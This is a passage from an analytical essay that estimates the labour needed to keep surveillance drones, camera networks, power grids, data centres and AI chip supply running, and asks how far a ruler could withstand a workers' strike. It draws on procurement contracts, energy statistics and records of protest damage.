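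By August the United States had lost at least 45 Reaper drones, about a quarter of its fleet, since the war with Iran began in February, according to Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). General Atomics had stopped making the Reaper in 2025. The Air Force aimed to have 20 mission-ready successors by fiscal 2031, or perhaps two years sooner if it sped up the program. A ruler whose drone factory had closed because it lacked orders or workers would face a similar wait for replacements.

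Reapers last far longer when no enemy is shooting at them. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counts 12 lost in accidents since 2021, with causes including pilot error and a propeller that came off in flight. The fleet had about 230 aircraft in 2024, so the accident loss rate is roughly 1 percent a year.

### Small drones at the front

Mechanics matter less for drones that are soon destroyed. RUSI researchers estimated in 2022 that Ukrainian quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, survived about three flights on average. In 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Workshops mostly prepare these drones for their only flight by checking the soldering, changing radios to avoid jamming and fixing drones that arrive faulty.

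The labour is in launching these drones. A strike crew typically has two to four people, including a pilot, someone to navigate or watch through a second drone, and someone to fit the battery and explosive. If three people launch 15 drones in a 12-hour shift, each drone takes 2.4 hours of crew time. If 70 percent of the drones fail, each one that reaches its target takes eight hours, which is more than the one to five hours assumed earlier for assembling such a drone in a workshop.

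If a reusable camera drone flies for half an hour and its battery takes an hour to recharge, a crew needs three batteries to keep it flying and someone to change them every half hour. Staffing that job around the clock takes about five people for a single drone.

### Docks that charge and swap batteries

A dock is a weatherproof box in which a drone lands and recharges by itself. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, says its Dock 2 recharges a drone from 20 to 90 percent in about half an hour and needs maintenance about twice a year. The maintenance figure is for the dock and does not include every repair to the drone. Ure and colleagues (2015) tested a machine that swaps the battery instead, and it made more than 100 swaps for three small drones during a three-hour mission.

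Both designs remove the need for a person beside the drone, but the batteries still age, and the added motors and contacts can jam or corrode. A three-hour test is far too short to show how often a mechanic would have to visit a dock in its second winter.

### Ground robots

Ground robots have to cope with kerbs, mud and stairs, and published figures show that they break down often. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) reviewed ten studies of military and rescue robots and found that they ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. At those rates, a robot that patrolled 12 hours a day would fail between 219 and 730 times a year. If each repair took two hours, one mechanic could look after one to four robots. Today's robots should do much better on smooth pavements, but confirming this would require service records, which security companies rarely publish.

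Some robots need human escorts as well as mechanics. In September 2023, New York's police began testing a K5, a wheeled security robot made by Knightscope, in the Times Square subway station. Officers often accompanied it, and the police had withdrawn it by February 2024.

### A city with 3,000 drones

Suppose a city keeps 1,000 small drones in the air at all times. Each flies for half an hour and then spends an hour in its dock, so the city needs 3,000. The fleet flies 8.76 million hours a year, or eight hours a day per drone. The table applies the headcount formula to this fleet and lists batteries, docks and recoveries separately. All the assumptions are invented except two. The 400 flights per battery is a typical rating for a drone of this kind, and the 20 hours to build each drone comes from the earlier rough estimate by weight.

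| Job | Assumption | Hours a year | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults | one per 50 flying hours, two hours each with travel | 350,400 | 195 |
| Changing worn batteries | after 400 flights, half an hour each | 21,900 | 12 |
| Servicing docks | two visits a year, three hours each | 18,000 | 10 |
| Recovering crashed drones | one per 2,000 flying hours, four hours each | 17,520 | 10 |
| Building new drones | 1,000 flying hours of life, 20 hours each | 175,200 | 97 |
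| Building new batteries | one hour each | 43,800 | 24 |
| Total | | 626,820 | about 350 |

Without automation, watching and piloting the drones would take far more people than all of this. One operator per airborne drone means 1,000 posts, or about 4,900 people. If software let each operator supervise ten drones, the city would need about 490 people, and at 100 drones each it would need 49. Those operators do frontline enforcement, so replacing them doesn't change the size of the support workforce.

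The repair figure is the one most likely to be wrong. It amounts to 0.04 hours of work per flying hour, while an hour of Reaper patrol takes about 16 hours of maintenance. A four-kilogram electric drone is much simpler than an armed aircraft, but even half an hour of repairs per flying hour would require about 2,400 mechanics. If the drones waited in their docks and flew only one hour a day, the whole support workforce would be about 50 people.

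Even a workforce this small could have a lot of leverage. At one fault per 50 flying hours and eight hours of flying a day, each drone develops a fault about once every six days. If every fault grounded a drone and all the mechanics stopped work, half the fleet would be out of action in a little over four days. A ruler who cut flying to one hour a day could extend that to about five weeks.

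## Installing and repairing surveillance cameras and sensors

A camera on a pole needs much less attention than a patrol drone because it has no propellers to break and no battery to change every half hour. But a camera network needs more kinds of worker, because most of its equipment is away from the pole. The Nanjing market regulator's *Maintenance specification of public safety video surveillance system* (2022), which the city's police drafted, covers equipment including lenses, roadside cabinets, fibre, servers and backup power.

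| Part | Who installs and repairs it |
|---|---|
| Poles, foundations and ducts | Construction crews, often with a lift truck |
| Cameras, housings and night lamps | Technicians who mount, aim, focus and clean them |
| Roadside cabinets and mains supply | Electricians |
| Fibre and switches | Fibre splicers and network engineers |
| Servers and storage disks | Computer technicians |
| Software that links the cameras | Programmers and system administrators |

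The table leaves out the control-room staff who watch the screens and the data-centre staff who keep the larger systems running.

The Changzhou police bureau (2023) agreed to a contract worth 15.88 million yuan (about $2.3 million) to extend its surveillance network. Of this, 33 percent was for software, 28 percent for cameras and other roadside equipment, 22 percent for connecting cameras that the police did not own, 9 percent for renting fibre, and 8 percent for servers and transmission equipment.

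### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

China has more than 200 million public and private security cameras, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They belong to several overlapping programmes. The Ministry of Public Security oversees Skynet, a police camera programme. Sharp Eyes began in 2015 to extend coverage to the countryside and connect rural and urban systems. The nine state and Communist Party bodies that issued its founding document wanted cameras to cover public spaces everywhere by the end of 2020, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*.

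ChinaFile, an American online magazine, examined about 76,000 government procurement notices and found that at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* puts spending on the Sharp Eyes surveillance programme at more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) over five years. Divided among 200 million cameras, that would be 70 yuan (about $10) each, far too little to buy and install them. Other programmes and private owners must have paid for most of the cameras.

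Holly Chik of the South China Morning Post reported in 2020 that the network remained highly fragmented and had no nationwide link. In Beihai, a city on the south coast, for example, the police's *Beihai Safe City Phase III Maintenance Project 2026–2028* calls for one company to maintain equipment from six earlier projects, including red-light cameras, school security and an airport junction. A strike at that company would affect only some of one city's cameras, so workers who wanted to disable the whole network would have to organise across a great many contractors.

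Some of these contractors belong to companies better known for other businesses. According to the Jintan police's *2024 Road Traffic Monitoring Equipment Maintenance Project* (2024), a subsidiary of the phone operator China Mobile won the contract to maintain 3,008 traffic-monitoring devices in Jintan, a district of Changzhou. The police therefore depend on civilian technicians whose employer has other customers.

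### What the police require of repair crews

Hongkou, a central district of Shanghai, published its 2026 camera maintenance terms in Shanghai Tongzheng Tendering's *Self-Built Image Monitoring Maintenance Project*. The contractor must maintain 865 camera points, with at least six people and three vehicles based in the district. That minimum is about seven people per 1,000 points. Two of the six work at police headquarters, checking the video and collecting fault reports from nine police stations.

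The table compares Hongkou's terms with Nanjing's standard and with those of the Shangjie district police in Zhengzhou (2026).

| Place | Minimum resident staff | Time to arrive | Time to repair an ordinary fault | Share of cameras that must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hongkou, Shanghai | 6 | 2 hours | 24 hours | 98% |
| Shangjie, Zhengzhou | 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 100% when the police accept the system |
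| Nanjing | no set number | 2 hours | 12 hours | no set minimum |

Six people is probably too few for Hongkou's requirements. The contractor has to check the video around the clock, which alone would take about five people. The other four resident staff would have to inspect every point once a month, or 10,380 visits a year. If each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would have about 42 minutes of labour per visit, including travel and all repairs. If they worked in pairs, as people who use lift trucks often do, each visit could last about 21 minutes. The contractor would probably need to bring in other staff for larger jobs.

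The count also omits people who work for the contractor's suppliers. The contractor rents the fibre, poles and mains connection from others for 368 of the points.

Besides repairs, Hongkou's police require the contractor to keep at least 50 complete sets of spare camera equipment and to be able to install them within two hours. At sensitive times, or when crowds gather, it must add cameras wherever the police ask. A strike by its crews would therefore make it harder for the police to watch a new protest site, even if all the existing cameras still worked.

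In Shangjie, the police help supervise the resident technicians' attendance, and the contractor must give a month's notice and get police consent to replace any of them. These terms are ordinary for sensitive work, but they also let the police know who the technicians are, which would help a ruler who wanted to stop them from refusing to work.

### How a neglected network fails

When crews repair faults quickly, few cameras are out of action at any moment. The share is roughly:

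share out of action = faults per camera per year × days to repair ÷ 365

Suppose each camera develops one fault a year on average. If crews repair it within a day, about 0.3 percent of cameras are out at any time. If repairs take a month, the share is about 8 percent. If repairs stop altogether, half the cameras will have failed after a little over eight months.

Hongkou's 98 percent target is looser than its 24-hour repair deadline. If every repair took a day, each point could fail seven times a year and the contractor would still meet the target. Either the equipment breaks down often or the police have given the contractor a wide margin.

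Dozens of cameras may share a switch, a fibre or a server, so many can fail at once. Nanjing's repair deadlines reflect this, giving crews 12 hours to fix one camera, six if part of the system fails and three if all of it does. After a gunman shot ten people on a Brooklyn subway train in April 2022, New York officials found that a fault had cut the video feed to police from the cameras at the station where the train stopped.

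Official counts of working cameras can include some whose view has gradually worsened. Nanjing counts a camera as intact if the software lists it as online and its live video plays smoothly, so a camera with a dirty lens or a tree grown in front of it could pass. The city therefore also requires crews to clean each camera and clear obstructions at least once a month, and it checks separately whether the recordings are still available.

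### Attacks on cameras in London

London's ultra low emission zone charges drivers of more polluting vehicles, using cameras that read number plates. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, extended the zone to all of London on 29 August 2023. It was installing 2,750 cameras in the new areas, according to City A.M.'s *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*, while opponents cut their cables, covered their lenses or stole them.

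Police recorded 987 crimes against London's Ulez cameras in seven months of 2023, including 220 thefts (Guernsey Press, *Ulez cameras vandalised and stolen with 987 crimes recorded in seven months*, 2023). They had charged only three people, and one of those cases had ended. If all the crimes were against the 2,750 new cameras, the rate was about 0.6 per camera per year. This is approximate because some of the crimes may have been against older cameras, and TfL was still installing the new ones.

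Activists counted far more damage. Their crowd-sourced map listed 4,536 damaged cameras in just over a year, according to South West Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023*. At up to £10,000 a camera, that would cost as much as £45 million. The activists had a reason to exaggerate, and TfL said the true cost was "significantly lower" but wouldn't publish it, to avoid encouraging more attacks. *IC-346140-D6G3*, a decision by Britain's information regulator, the ICO, shows that TfL was still refusing in September 2024.

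In *Eight arrests for conspiracy to destroy ULEZ cameras*, which describes raids in July 2025, the Metropolitan Police allege that one suspect had helped threaten and harass a team sent to repair a camera. If such threats keep willing workers away, a ruler may have to send guards with every repair van.

### Lamp posts and traffic lights in Hong Kong

In August 2019, protesters in Hong Kong's Kowloon Bay pulled down or damaged about 20 "smart" lamp posts, South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong protesters cast ‘dark day’ over city’s innovation sector* reported. The posts carried sensors and cameras, and people feared they had links to mainland China. The government planned about 400, but only the first 50 went up that summer, according to OpenGov Asia, so protesters may have damaged in one day two-fifths of the posts installed.

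Hong Kong kept better records of damage to its traffic lights, which also stand on poles and depend on cables and roadside cabinets. According to the government, people damaged 740 sets about 1,590 times from June to December 2019. They damaged 375 sets once and the other 365 about 1,215 times, an average of more than three times each. One set was damaged 17 times. Many of the repairs were to lights that people then broke again.

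Crews fell behind when the damage became more serious. In October and November, people burnt controllers and cut cables, which workers had to replace. About 80 sets were still under repair in late November, according to the Hong Kong government's *Latest situation on damaged traffic lights*. Officials hoped to restore 40 percent of the broken lights within a week. By early January crews had repaired all 740 sets for HK$40 million, according to The Star's *Repairs to Hong Kong's traffic damaged by protests cost HK$65m* (2020). That is about HK$25,000 (US$3,200) per attack. The Hong Kong Highways Department later wrote, more cautiously, that the lights had "by and large" resumed working by the end of February. Existing government staff oversaw the work, and the department had no separate count of the people involved.

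Spare parts could have run out before workers did. China Daily's *Hong Kong spends $3.85m repairing traffic lights damaged by rioters* (2019) reported that the city used more than 5,000 lamps and 100 controllers, which would normally have lasted ten years. Using ten years' parts in seven months is about 17 times the normal rate. At that rate, a year's stock would last three weeks. Reports on the protests give much less detail about security cameras. The Hong Kong government reported spending HK$1.57 million on repairing or replacing them from June 2019 to May 2020, but maintenance contracts covered some of the damage.

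### Technicians for a million cameras

At London's rate of about 0.6 attacks per camera per year, a million cameras would need roughly 615,000 repairs a year. If each repair took two people four hours, including travel, the work would occupy about 2,700 full-time technicians.

Nanjing's monthly visits would take even more labour. A million cameras need 12 million visits a year, which at half an hour each takes about 3,300 workers and brings the total to about 6,000. Scaling up Hongkou's staffing gives about 6,900 people for a million camera points. The two results are close partly by luck, since the repair and visiting times are invented. A point may also hold several cameras, so Hongkou could have fewer people per camera.

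If crews visited every three months, inspections would take only about 1,100 people and the total would fall to about 3,800, but more cameras would be dirty or badly aimed between visits. If attacks rose to the activists' rate of about 1.5 per camera per year, repairs alone would take about 6,700 people. Neither estimate includes the workers who make new cameras, whose hours would go into the replacement half of the headcount formula.

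At Hongkou's ratio, China's 200 million cameras would need about 1.4 million technicians. The real number is probably much lower, because few shopkeepers pay anyone to inspect their cameras every month.

Installation takes far more labour at the start. If a crew of four needs two eight-hour days to put up a pole, lay the cables and connect one camera, installing a million cameras takes 64 million hours of work. That would occupy about 35,600 people for a year, or about 7,100 for five years. A ruler who already has a network can avoid this work for as long as the poles and ducts last.

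### Solar cameras, shop cameras and phones

Solar-powered cameras that send video over the mobile network need no trench, mains connection or fibre. If two people could install one in half a day, a million would take 8 million hours of work, or about 4,400 people for a year, one-eighth of the labour for wired cameras. Crews would still have to clean the panels and replace the batteries. At one hour per battery every five years, the replacements would take about 110 full-time workers. The solar panels might also make the cameras more attractive to thieves. The cameras would depend on phone masts, which need electricity and their own technicians.

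A government can avoid much of the work of installing and repairing cameras by using ones that other people own. The Guangzhou government's *Regulations on Public Safety Video Systems* (2007, last revised in 2019) require video systems at places such as explosives stores, railway stations and car parks, and who pays depends on the type of site. Car-park owners who must provide cameras must also arrange the repairs.

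The police still have to connect these cameras to their own systems. Changzhou's contract set aside 3.5 million yuan for this. In Jiading, another Shanghai district, the police's *Jiading Public Safety Video Network Platform* (2026) invites companies to maintain a separate platform for non-police cameras, among other equipment. The contractor must provide routine service during office hours and emergency help at any time. If the platform failed, the police would lose their connection to all the private cameras at once, though each might still record for its owner.

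If each owner spent an hour a year looking after a camera, a million cameras would take the equivalent of about 560 full-time workers. A union couldn't call these owners out on strike, but any of them could unplug a camera, and the police would then have to notice the outage and send someone to the address. Sharp Eyes also gave some households the unpaid work of watching footage. CSET describes residents who could follow live footage through a special television box and press a button to call the police.

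Phones leave the most work to their owners. A phone can report its location, and its owner buys, charges and replaces it, so the police do not have to send anyone. If charging takes a minute a day, the owners of a million phones spend about 6 million hours a year on it, equal to roughly 3,400 full-time workers. The ruler pays nothing for this because owners do it for their own convenience. But owners can leave their phones at home when they go to a protest, and street cameras can still film them there unless someone disables the cameras.

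## The workers who run power stations, grids and data centres

Cameras and phone masts use little electricity, but they stop working without it, as do the data centres that process the video. The people who generate and deliver that electricity also serve hospitals, factories and homes, so official statistics count them for the whole economy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, publishes the broadest count. Its *World Energy Employment 2025* reports that the power sector employed 22.6 million people in 2024, about 14.2 million in generation and 8.5 million in transmission, distribution and storage. About 7.3 million of the total worked in construction and installation, 3.5 million made equipment, 2.5 million worked in wholesale and transport, and the other 9.4 million did jobs such as engineering, maintenance and grid control. Another 6.1 million supplied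 coal and 12.4 million supplied oil and gas, though much of that fuel is not used in power stations.

The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) gives a finer breakdown for one country.

| Work in the United States, 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Mining and extracting fuel | 405,000 |
| Building power plants | 294,000 |
| Running utilities' power plants | 192,000 |
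| Building power lines, pipelines and storage | 555,000 |
| Running electricity and gas networks | 457,000 |
| Moving oil and gas through long-distance pipelines | 57,800 |

The department doesn't separate transmission (the high-voltage lines between regions) from distribution (the local wires). About 650,000 people, or roughly one American in 500, run the plants and networks. Electricity would keep flowing if the 850,000 builders in the table stopped work.

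The IEA estimates that China's grids employ 2.4 million people, 42 percent of them in construction, which leaves about 1.4 million for everything else. Most work for State Grid, the state company that supplies more than a billion people. Published headcounts for State Grid range from under 0.9 million to about 1.4 million, probably because some include subsidiaries that others omit.

### Workers for each gigawatt

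A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large reactor. The IEA estimates how many jobs in each technology involve running existing plants, and dividing those jobs by the technology's world capacity gives a rough staffing rate. The last column divides by average output instead, because a data centre needs power day and night and a solar farm can't generate it at night. Capacity and output are rounded world totals for 2024.

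| Source | Jobs running plants | Capacity, GW | Average output, GW | Workers per GW of capacity | Workers per GW of average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.25 million | 2,200 | 1,210 | about 570 | about 1,000 |
| Gas | 0.6 million | 1,900 | 775 | about 320 | about 770 |
| Nuclear | 0.36 million | 380 | 315 | about 950 | about 1,100 |
| Wind | at most 0.68 million | 1,130 | 285 | at most 600 | at most 2,400 |
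| Solar | at most 0.6 million | 2,200 | 245 | at most 270 | at most 2,400 |

The wind figure includes parts distributors and lorry drivers. The solar figure is what remains after subtracting manufacturing, installation, wholesale and transport, so it still includes engineers who design new projects and people who look after rooftop panels.

American figures are lower for coal and nuclear power. Vinoski and Hiatt (2026) cite 57,900 workers in nuclear generation, or about 600 per GW. MyChesCo's *U.S. Energy Jobs Fell 1% in 2025 as Grid Hiring Grew* reports that coal generation gained 2,800 workers, or 5 percent, which implies a total of nearly 60,000. The American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) puts coal at 14 percent of nearly 1.4 terawatts of generating capacity, or about 196 GW, so American coal plants have about 300 workers per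 GW. A ruler in a country with older plants and cheaper labour might need twice as many.

Estimates of how many workers a power source needs can depend more on who is counted than on the technology. The Dallas Fed, a branch of the American central bank, notes that in 2022 the Department of Energy counted 125,000 wind workers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8,000. With about 140 GW of turbines, that is 890 workers per GW by the first count and 57 by the second. The bureau's industry codes put many wind workers in other industries. Its lower figure is closer to what a ruler would need to keep finished turbines running, though it misses some repair contractors.

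Counting fuel supply raises the number of workers a coal plant needs. If about two-thirds of the world's coal goes to power stations, roughly 4 million of the 6.1 million coal workers supply them, or about 1,850 per GW of capacity. That is three times as many as work in the plants themselves. Output per coal miner has risen 34 percent since 2015, which the IEA attributes mainly to mechanisation.

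Automation has also removed some grid jobs. Smart meters send readings automatically, and drones now do some of the line inspections that technicians used to do. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of the grid workforce in operation and maintenance fell from 59 to 56 percent, but the total workforce grew, so the number of people doing this work probably didn't fall. The IEA finds that current uses of artificial intelligence do little to reduce the need for people in construction, operation and maintenance, because most of that work is manual.

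### A control room without operators

Supply on a power grid has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls on the generators handle small changes. Operators do the slower work of starting plants before the evening peak, switching equipment to hold the voltage steady and keeping enough in reserve to survive the loss of any one line or power station. After such a loss, they rearrange the power flows, usually within about half an hour, so that the grid can survive another.

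If the operators walked out, the first serious fault might do no harm, but the second could black out a whole region. If such faults occurred at random, once every two days on average, the second would come after four days on average but could come on the first afternoon.

Something close to this happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003, an ordinary warm day. Shortly after 2 p.m. the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company. The operators were at their desks but didn't know that their lines were failing. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three high-voltage lines sagged into trees, and their power shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Soon after 4:10, about two hours after the alarms stopped working, the blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost electricity.

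Software could probably replace control-room operators sooner than line crews, since operators already do most of their work on screens. But a ruler would have to test it before a strike, because a collapsed grid is hard to restart. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans before they can start. Operators begin with the few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams, then connect other plants and districts, matching supply to demand at each step. When Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds on 28 April 2025, staff restored nearly all of it by the next morning, with help from neighbouring grids.

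A strike by line crews would take longer to cut off power. American customers lose power a little more than once a year on average, and someone usually has to go out and fix the fault. If every outage became permanent, half of all customers would be without power after about eight months. It would take longer if some faults cleared by themselves, but one bad storm could do it in a night. If street cameras also broke down once a year on average and nobody repaired them or their power lines, half would stop working in about four months.

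### Coal, gas, nuclear and solar plants without staff or fuel

The same strike would affect each kind of plant differently. The times in the table are rough.

| Plant | Operators leave | Fuel deliveries stop | Mechanics leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | stops within hours | two weeks to three months | weeks |
| Gas, fed by pipeline | hours to days | hours, or days with stored diesel | weeks to months |
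| Nuclear | must shut down, and still needs people | up to two years | weeks |
| Solar with batteries | keeps running | needs none | years |

A 1 GW coal plant at full output burns about 9,500 tonnes a day, roughly one long trainload. A pile of 300,000 tonnes would last a month, but drivers have to push the coal onto conveyors, and others have to keep the mills running and clear the ash. The bunkers above the boilers typically hold less than a day's supply, so the plant would stop within a day if the yard crew left, even with a full pile outside.

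Gas plants have no yard crew, and operators can run some of them from a distant control room. But they usually store no gas, so they depend on the people who run the wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors. Some compressors run on electricity, so a power cut can reduce the gas supply, and a gas shortage can cause more power cuts. Both happened in Texas during the February 2021 freeze.

A reactor holds enough fuel for 18 months to two years, so a ruler could ignore a strike by its fuel suppliers but not one by its operators. Regulators require a minimum crew, and a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. A day later the heat is still about half a percent of full thermal power, or some 15 megawatts (MW) for a plant that generates 1 GW of electricity. Pumps must carry the heat away, and people must maintain them. When Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in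 March 2022, about 11,000 people worked at its six reactors. The last reactor stopped generating that September, but staff still had to keep all six cool. In the autumn of 2025 the plant lost its outside power lines for a month, and workers ran the cooling on diesel generators. Strikers at a reactor therefore can't all go home without endangering their neighbours, and a government can't simply lock them out.

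Reactor staff are also hard to replace. Nuclear companies told the IEA that workers learn about 60 percent of their skills on the job.

A solar farm needs no fuel, and software decides when to charge the batteries. If its inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, last ten years on average and fail at random, half would still work after almost seven years without a mechanic. Dust and weeds would cut the output sooner. But a four-hour battery doesn't last the night. Most solar inverters also synchronise with the surrounding grid and switch off when it fails, so a farm needs special inverters to keep running alone.

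Governments hold reserves in case fuel supplies are interrupted. During the Iran war, the IEA coordinated the release of 400 million barrels of crude oil in March 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock*. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, so the release equalled 20 days of that traffic. The IEA expects coal-rich countries to fall back on coal in future crises. A reserve of either fuel would give a government weeks to deal with striking tanker drivers, but only if other people were willing to move the fuel.

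### Ukraine's repair crews

Ukraine's electricity workers have kept a national grid running under attack for longer than anyone else in recent times. Russia began mass strikes on power stations and substations in October 2022. On 23 November that year, an attack cut off every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control and left most of the country without power. Workers reconnected the reactors within about two days.

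They could work so quickly because much of the damage was to lines and switchgear, which crews can replace or bypass. Power stations take much longer to repair. Attacks in the spring of 2024 knocked out about 9 GW of generating capacity, around half of the country's winter peak demand. Repairs took months where they were possible. Engineers took parts from closed power stations in Austria and Lithuania, because factories can need a year or more to deliver a large transformer.

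The number of workers may not have been the main limit on repairs in Ukraine. If attackers damaged 100 substations in a year and each repair took 100 people two 40-hour weeks, the work would take 800,000 hours, or about 440 full-time workers. Ukraine's power companies employ tens of thousands. The difficulty is having the right people and spares near each site when another missile may follow. Russian strikes have hit crews during repairs, and more than a hundred energy workers have died since 2022.

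A government that lost its own crews would have trouble borrowing foreign ones. The IEA reports that after storms in early 2025, several EU countries found that teams from neighbouring states couldn't operate local equipment or connect to local systems. Ukraine's allies found it easier to send hardware than line workers.

Ukraine's grid operators can also choose who loses power. When supply falls short, they cut off districts by rota and try to spare hospitals, water pumps and the army. As long as the operators obeyed him, a ruler with only half his grid working could spare the police data centre in the same way, and might not need a separate power supply for it.

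### Who works in a data centre

Data centres need far more workers to build than to run. Meta is building one in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with a planned power demand of at least 2 GW. When Meta and the state announced it in December 2024, they expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. At 2 GW, that is 250 builders and 25 permanent staff for each 100 MW. Both job numbers are promises made to win public support, and the permanent one may leave out contractors such as guards.

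Counting posts gives a higher figure for a smaller site. The table is for a hypothetical 100 MW data centre, with 4.9 people for each post that must be staffed around the clock.

| Work (invented staffing) | Posts around the clock | People |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and cooling technicians | 4 | 20 |
| Server and network technicians | 4 | 20 |
| Guards | 3 | 15 |
| Managers, cleaners and storekeepers, daytime only | | 15 |
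| Total | 11 | about 70 |

A campus twenty times the size wouldn't need twenty times as many gates or control rooms, which may explain most of the gap between 70 and 25.

Operators have already automated much of the monitoring. Google has let software control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, and when a server fails, other software moves its work to another machine. People still replace failed parts, run cables, test generators and mend leaks.

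In 2018 Microsoft tested how servers would do without technicians by sealing 864 of them in a steel vessel filled with nitrogen and leaving it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. They failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft suspected that the dry nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things both helped. The test didn't include the hot, densely packed processors that run large AI models. Still, a strike by server technicians could take months to have much effect.

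A data centre's most urgent need is electricity. When the grid fails, batteries in a typical data centre power it for the minutes until its diesel generators start, and the tanks usually hold enough fuel for a day or two. After that, the site needs grid power restored or regular fuel deliveries by tanker.

### A private supply for one large data centre

A ruler who feared a grid strike could generate his own electricity, and the machines in the street wouldn't need much. The city with 3,000 patrol drones would make about 17.5 million flights a year, which at 0.1 kilowatt-hours each would draw an average of 0.2 MW. A million cameras at 10 watts each would draw 10 MW. If processing each camera's video took another 20 watts, the servers would need 20 MW. At that rate, a 100 MW data centre could handle several million cameras.

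Companies already do this for commercial reasons. Elon Musk's company xAI ran its data centre in Memphis partly on portable gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. The table compares three ways to supply 100 MW continuously. The staffing figures are invented, and the fuel figures are calculated from ordinary engine efficiencies.

| Supply | Equipment | Fuel per day | People on site |
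|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | six 25 MW turbines, two of them spare | 600,000 cubic metres by pipe | about 30 |
| Diesel | engines of the same total size | 600,000 litres, or 20 tankers | about 30, plus 16 drivers |
| Solar | 800 MW of panels, batteries for 16 hours | none | about 40 |

At the world average for gas plants, 100 MW of output would take about 77 workers, so 30 may be too few. With the data centre's own 70 staff, the whole site would need between 100 and 150 people. If the same data centre drew from the public grid, its share of the world's 8.5 million grid workers would be about 240 people, in proportion to the power it used. That figure includes builders and equipment makers. But the data centre would depend on all the other workers who keep that grid running.

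Each site depends on workers elsewhere. The gas site stops if pipeline workers shut a valve. The diesel site needs drivers and a refinery, but it can stockpile fuel. A 30-day reserve is 18 million litres, which fits in one tank 40 metres wide and 15 metres high, and twelve such tanks would hold a year's supply.

The solar site depends on outsiders mainly while it is being built. China has 80 percent of the world's manufacturing jobs in solar panels and more than 90 percent in batteries, so it could stop the project by refusing to sell, though finished panels would keep working. The IEA's figures suggest that large solar farms need about 2,500 installers for a year per GW, so this one would need about 2,000. The panels would cover about 16 square kilometres, and guards or drones would have to watch the fence. The site is designed to supply power through the night but would still need diesel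 for a run of dark winter days.

Gas power has the longest wait. The IEA notes that turbine makers quote delivery times of up to seven years, so a ruler who ordered turbines when a strike began would get them much too late.

Mechanics matter on all three sites. Suppose each running turbine breaks down once in 60 days on average and nobody repairs it. With four running, one breaks down about every 15 days. The two spares cover the first two failures, and the third leaves the site a turbine short after about 45 days. Six extra spares would add about three months, so a ruler could spend money on spares to keep the site running longer without loyal mechanics.

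The scattered phone masts that carry video from cameras and drones also need power. If a city has 1,000 masts that use 3 kilowatts each, a generator at each would burn about 20 litres of diesel a day. With 500-litre tanks, crews would have to refill 40 masts daily. Five two-person crews could do that, which would take about 16 full-time workers, plus mechanics for the 1,000 small engines. Cameras without solar panels would still lose power when the street does.

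A few hundred people could therefore keep a city's surveillance powered during a grid strike, if the ruler had built the system in advance and the workers stayed on the job. They couldn't pump the city's water or keep its food cold. Their own families would also lose power, unless he had housed them on the site.

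## Chip factories and how long machines last without new chips

A data centre with its own generators still needs working chips. Most AI software runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A ruler who relies on GPUs therefore depends on the companies that make them and, if he can't buy more, on how quickly the ones he owns fail.

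### From quartz to a finished AI chip

Chip production starts with very pure quartz. Two companies mine most of it around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon in a quartz crucible, draw it out as a single crystal and slice it into discs 30 centimetres wide. TSMC lists five main suppliers of these wafers.

In the chip factory, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine prints a pattern on it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Etching machines cut the pattern into the wafer, and others add thin films of metal and insulator. The factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, which takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. Other companies make stacks of memory chips, and a packaging plant mounts the memory beside the processor on a shared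 base.

The staff figures for TSMC and ASML come from their annual reports for 2025. The others are rounded and date from about 2025.

| Step | Main firms | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | more than 44,000 |
| Etching, coating and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | about 36,000, 19,000, 20,000 and 15,000 |
| Processors | TSMC | 91,353 in February 2026 |
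| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | more than 70,000 and 30,000 in South Korea; about 50,000 at Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | more than 90,000 at ASE, about 28,000 at Amkor |

These firms also make chips and machines for phones, cars and other products, so very little of their labour goes into any one customer's order. TSMC's four largest sites can process more than 13 million wafers a year. If all the company's employees worked only on those wafers, each wafer would take about 12.5 hours of labour. A wafer yields perhaps 50 good AI processors of the largest size, so each processor would take about 15 minutes. A 100 MW data centre holds about 70,000 such processors, which would require 1,400 wafers, or about an hour's output from the four sites.

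Even if advanced wafers take ten times as much labour as the average, making those processors would occupy about 100 people for a year. But 100 people can't run a chip factory, so the ruler needs a company with tens of thousands of employees to accept his order. Almost no other company can make the most advanced chips.

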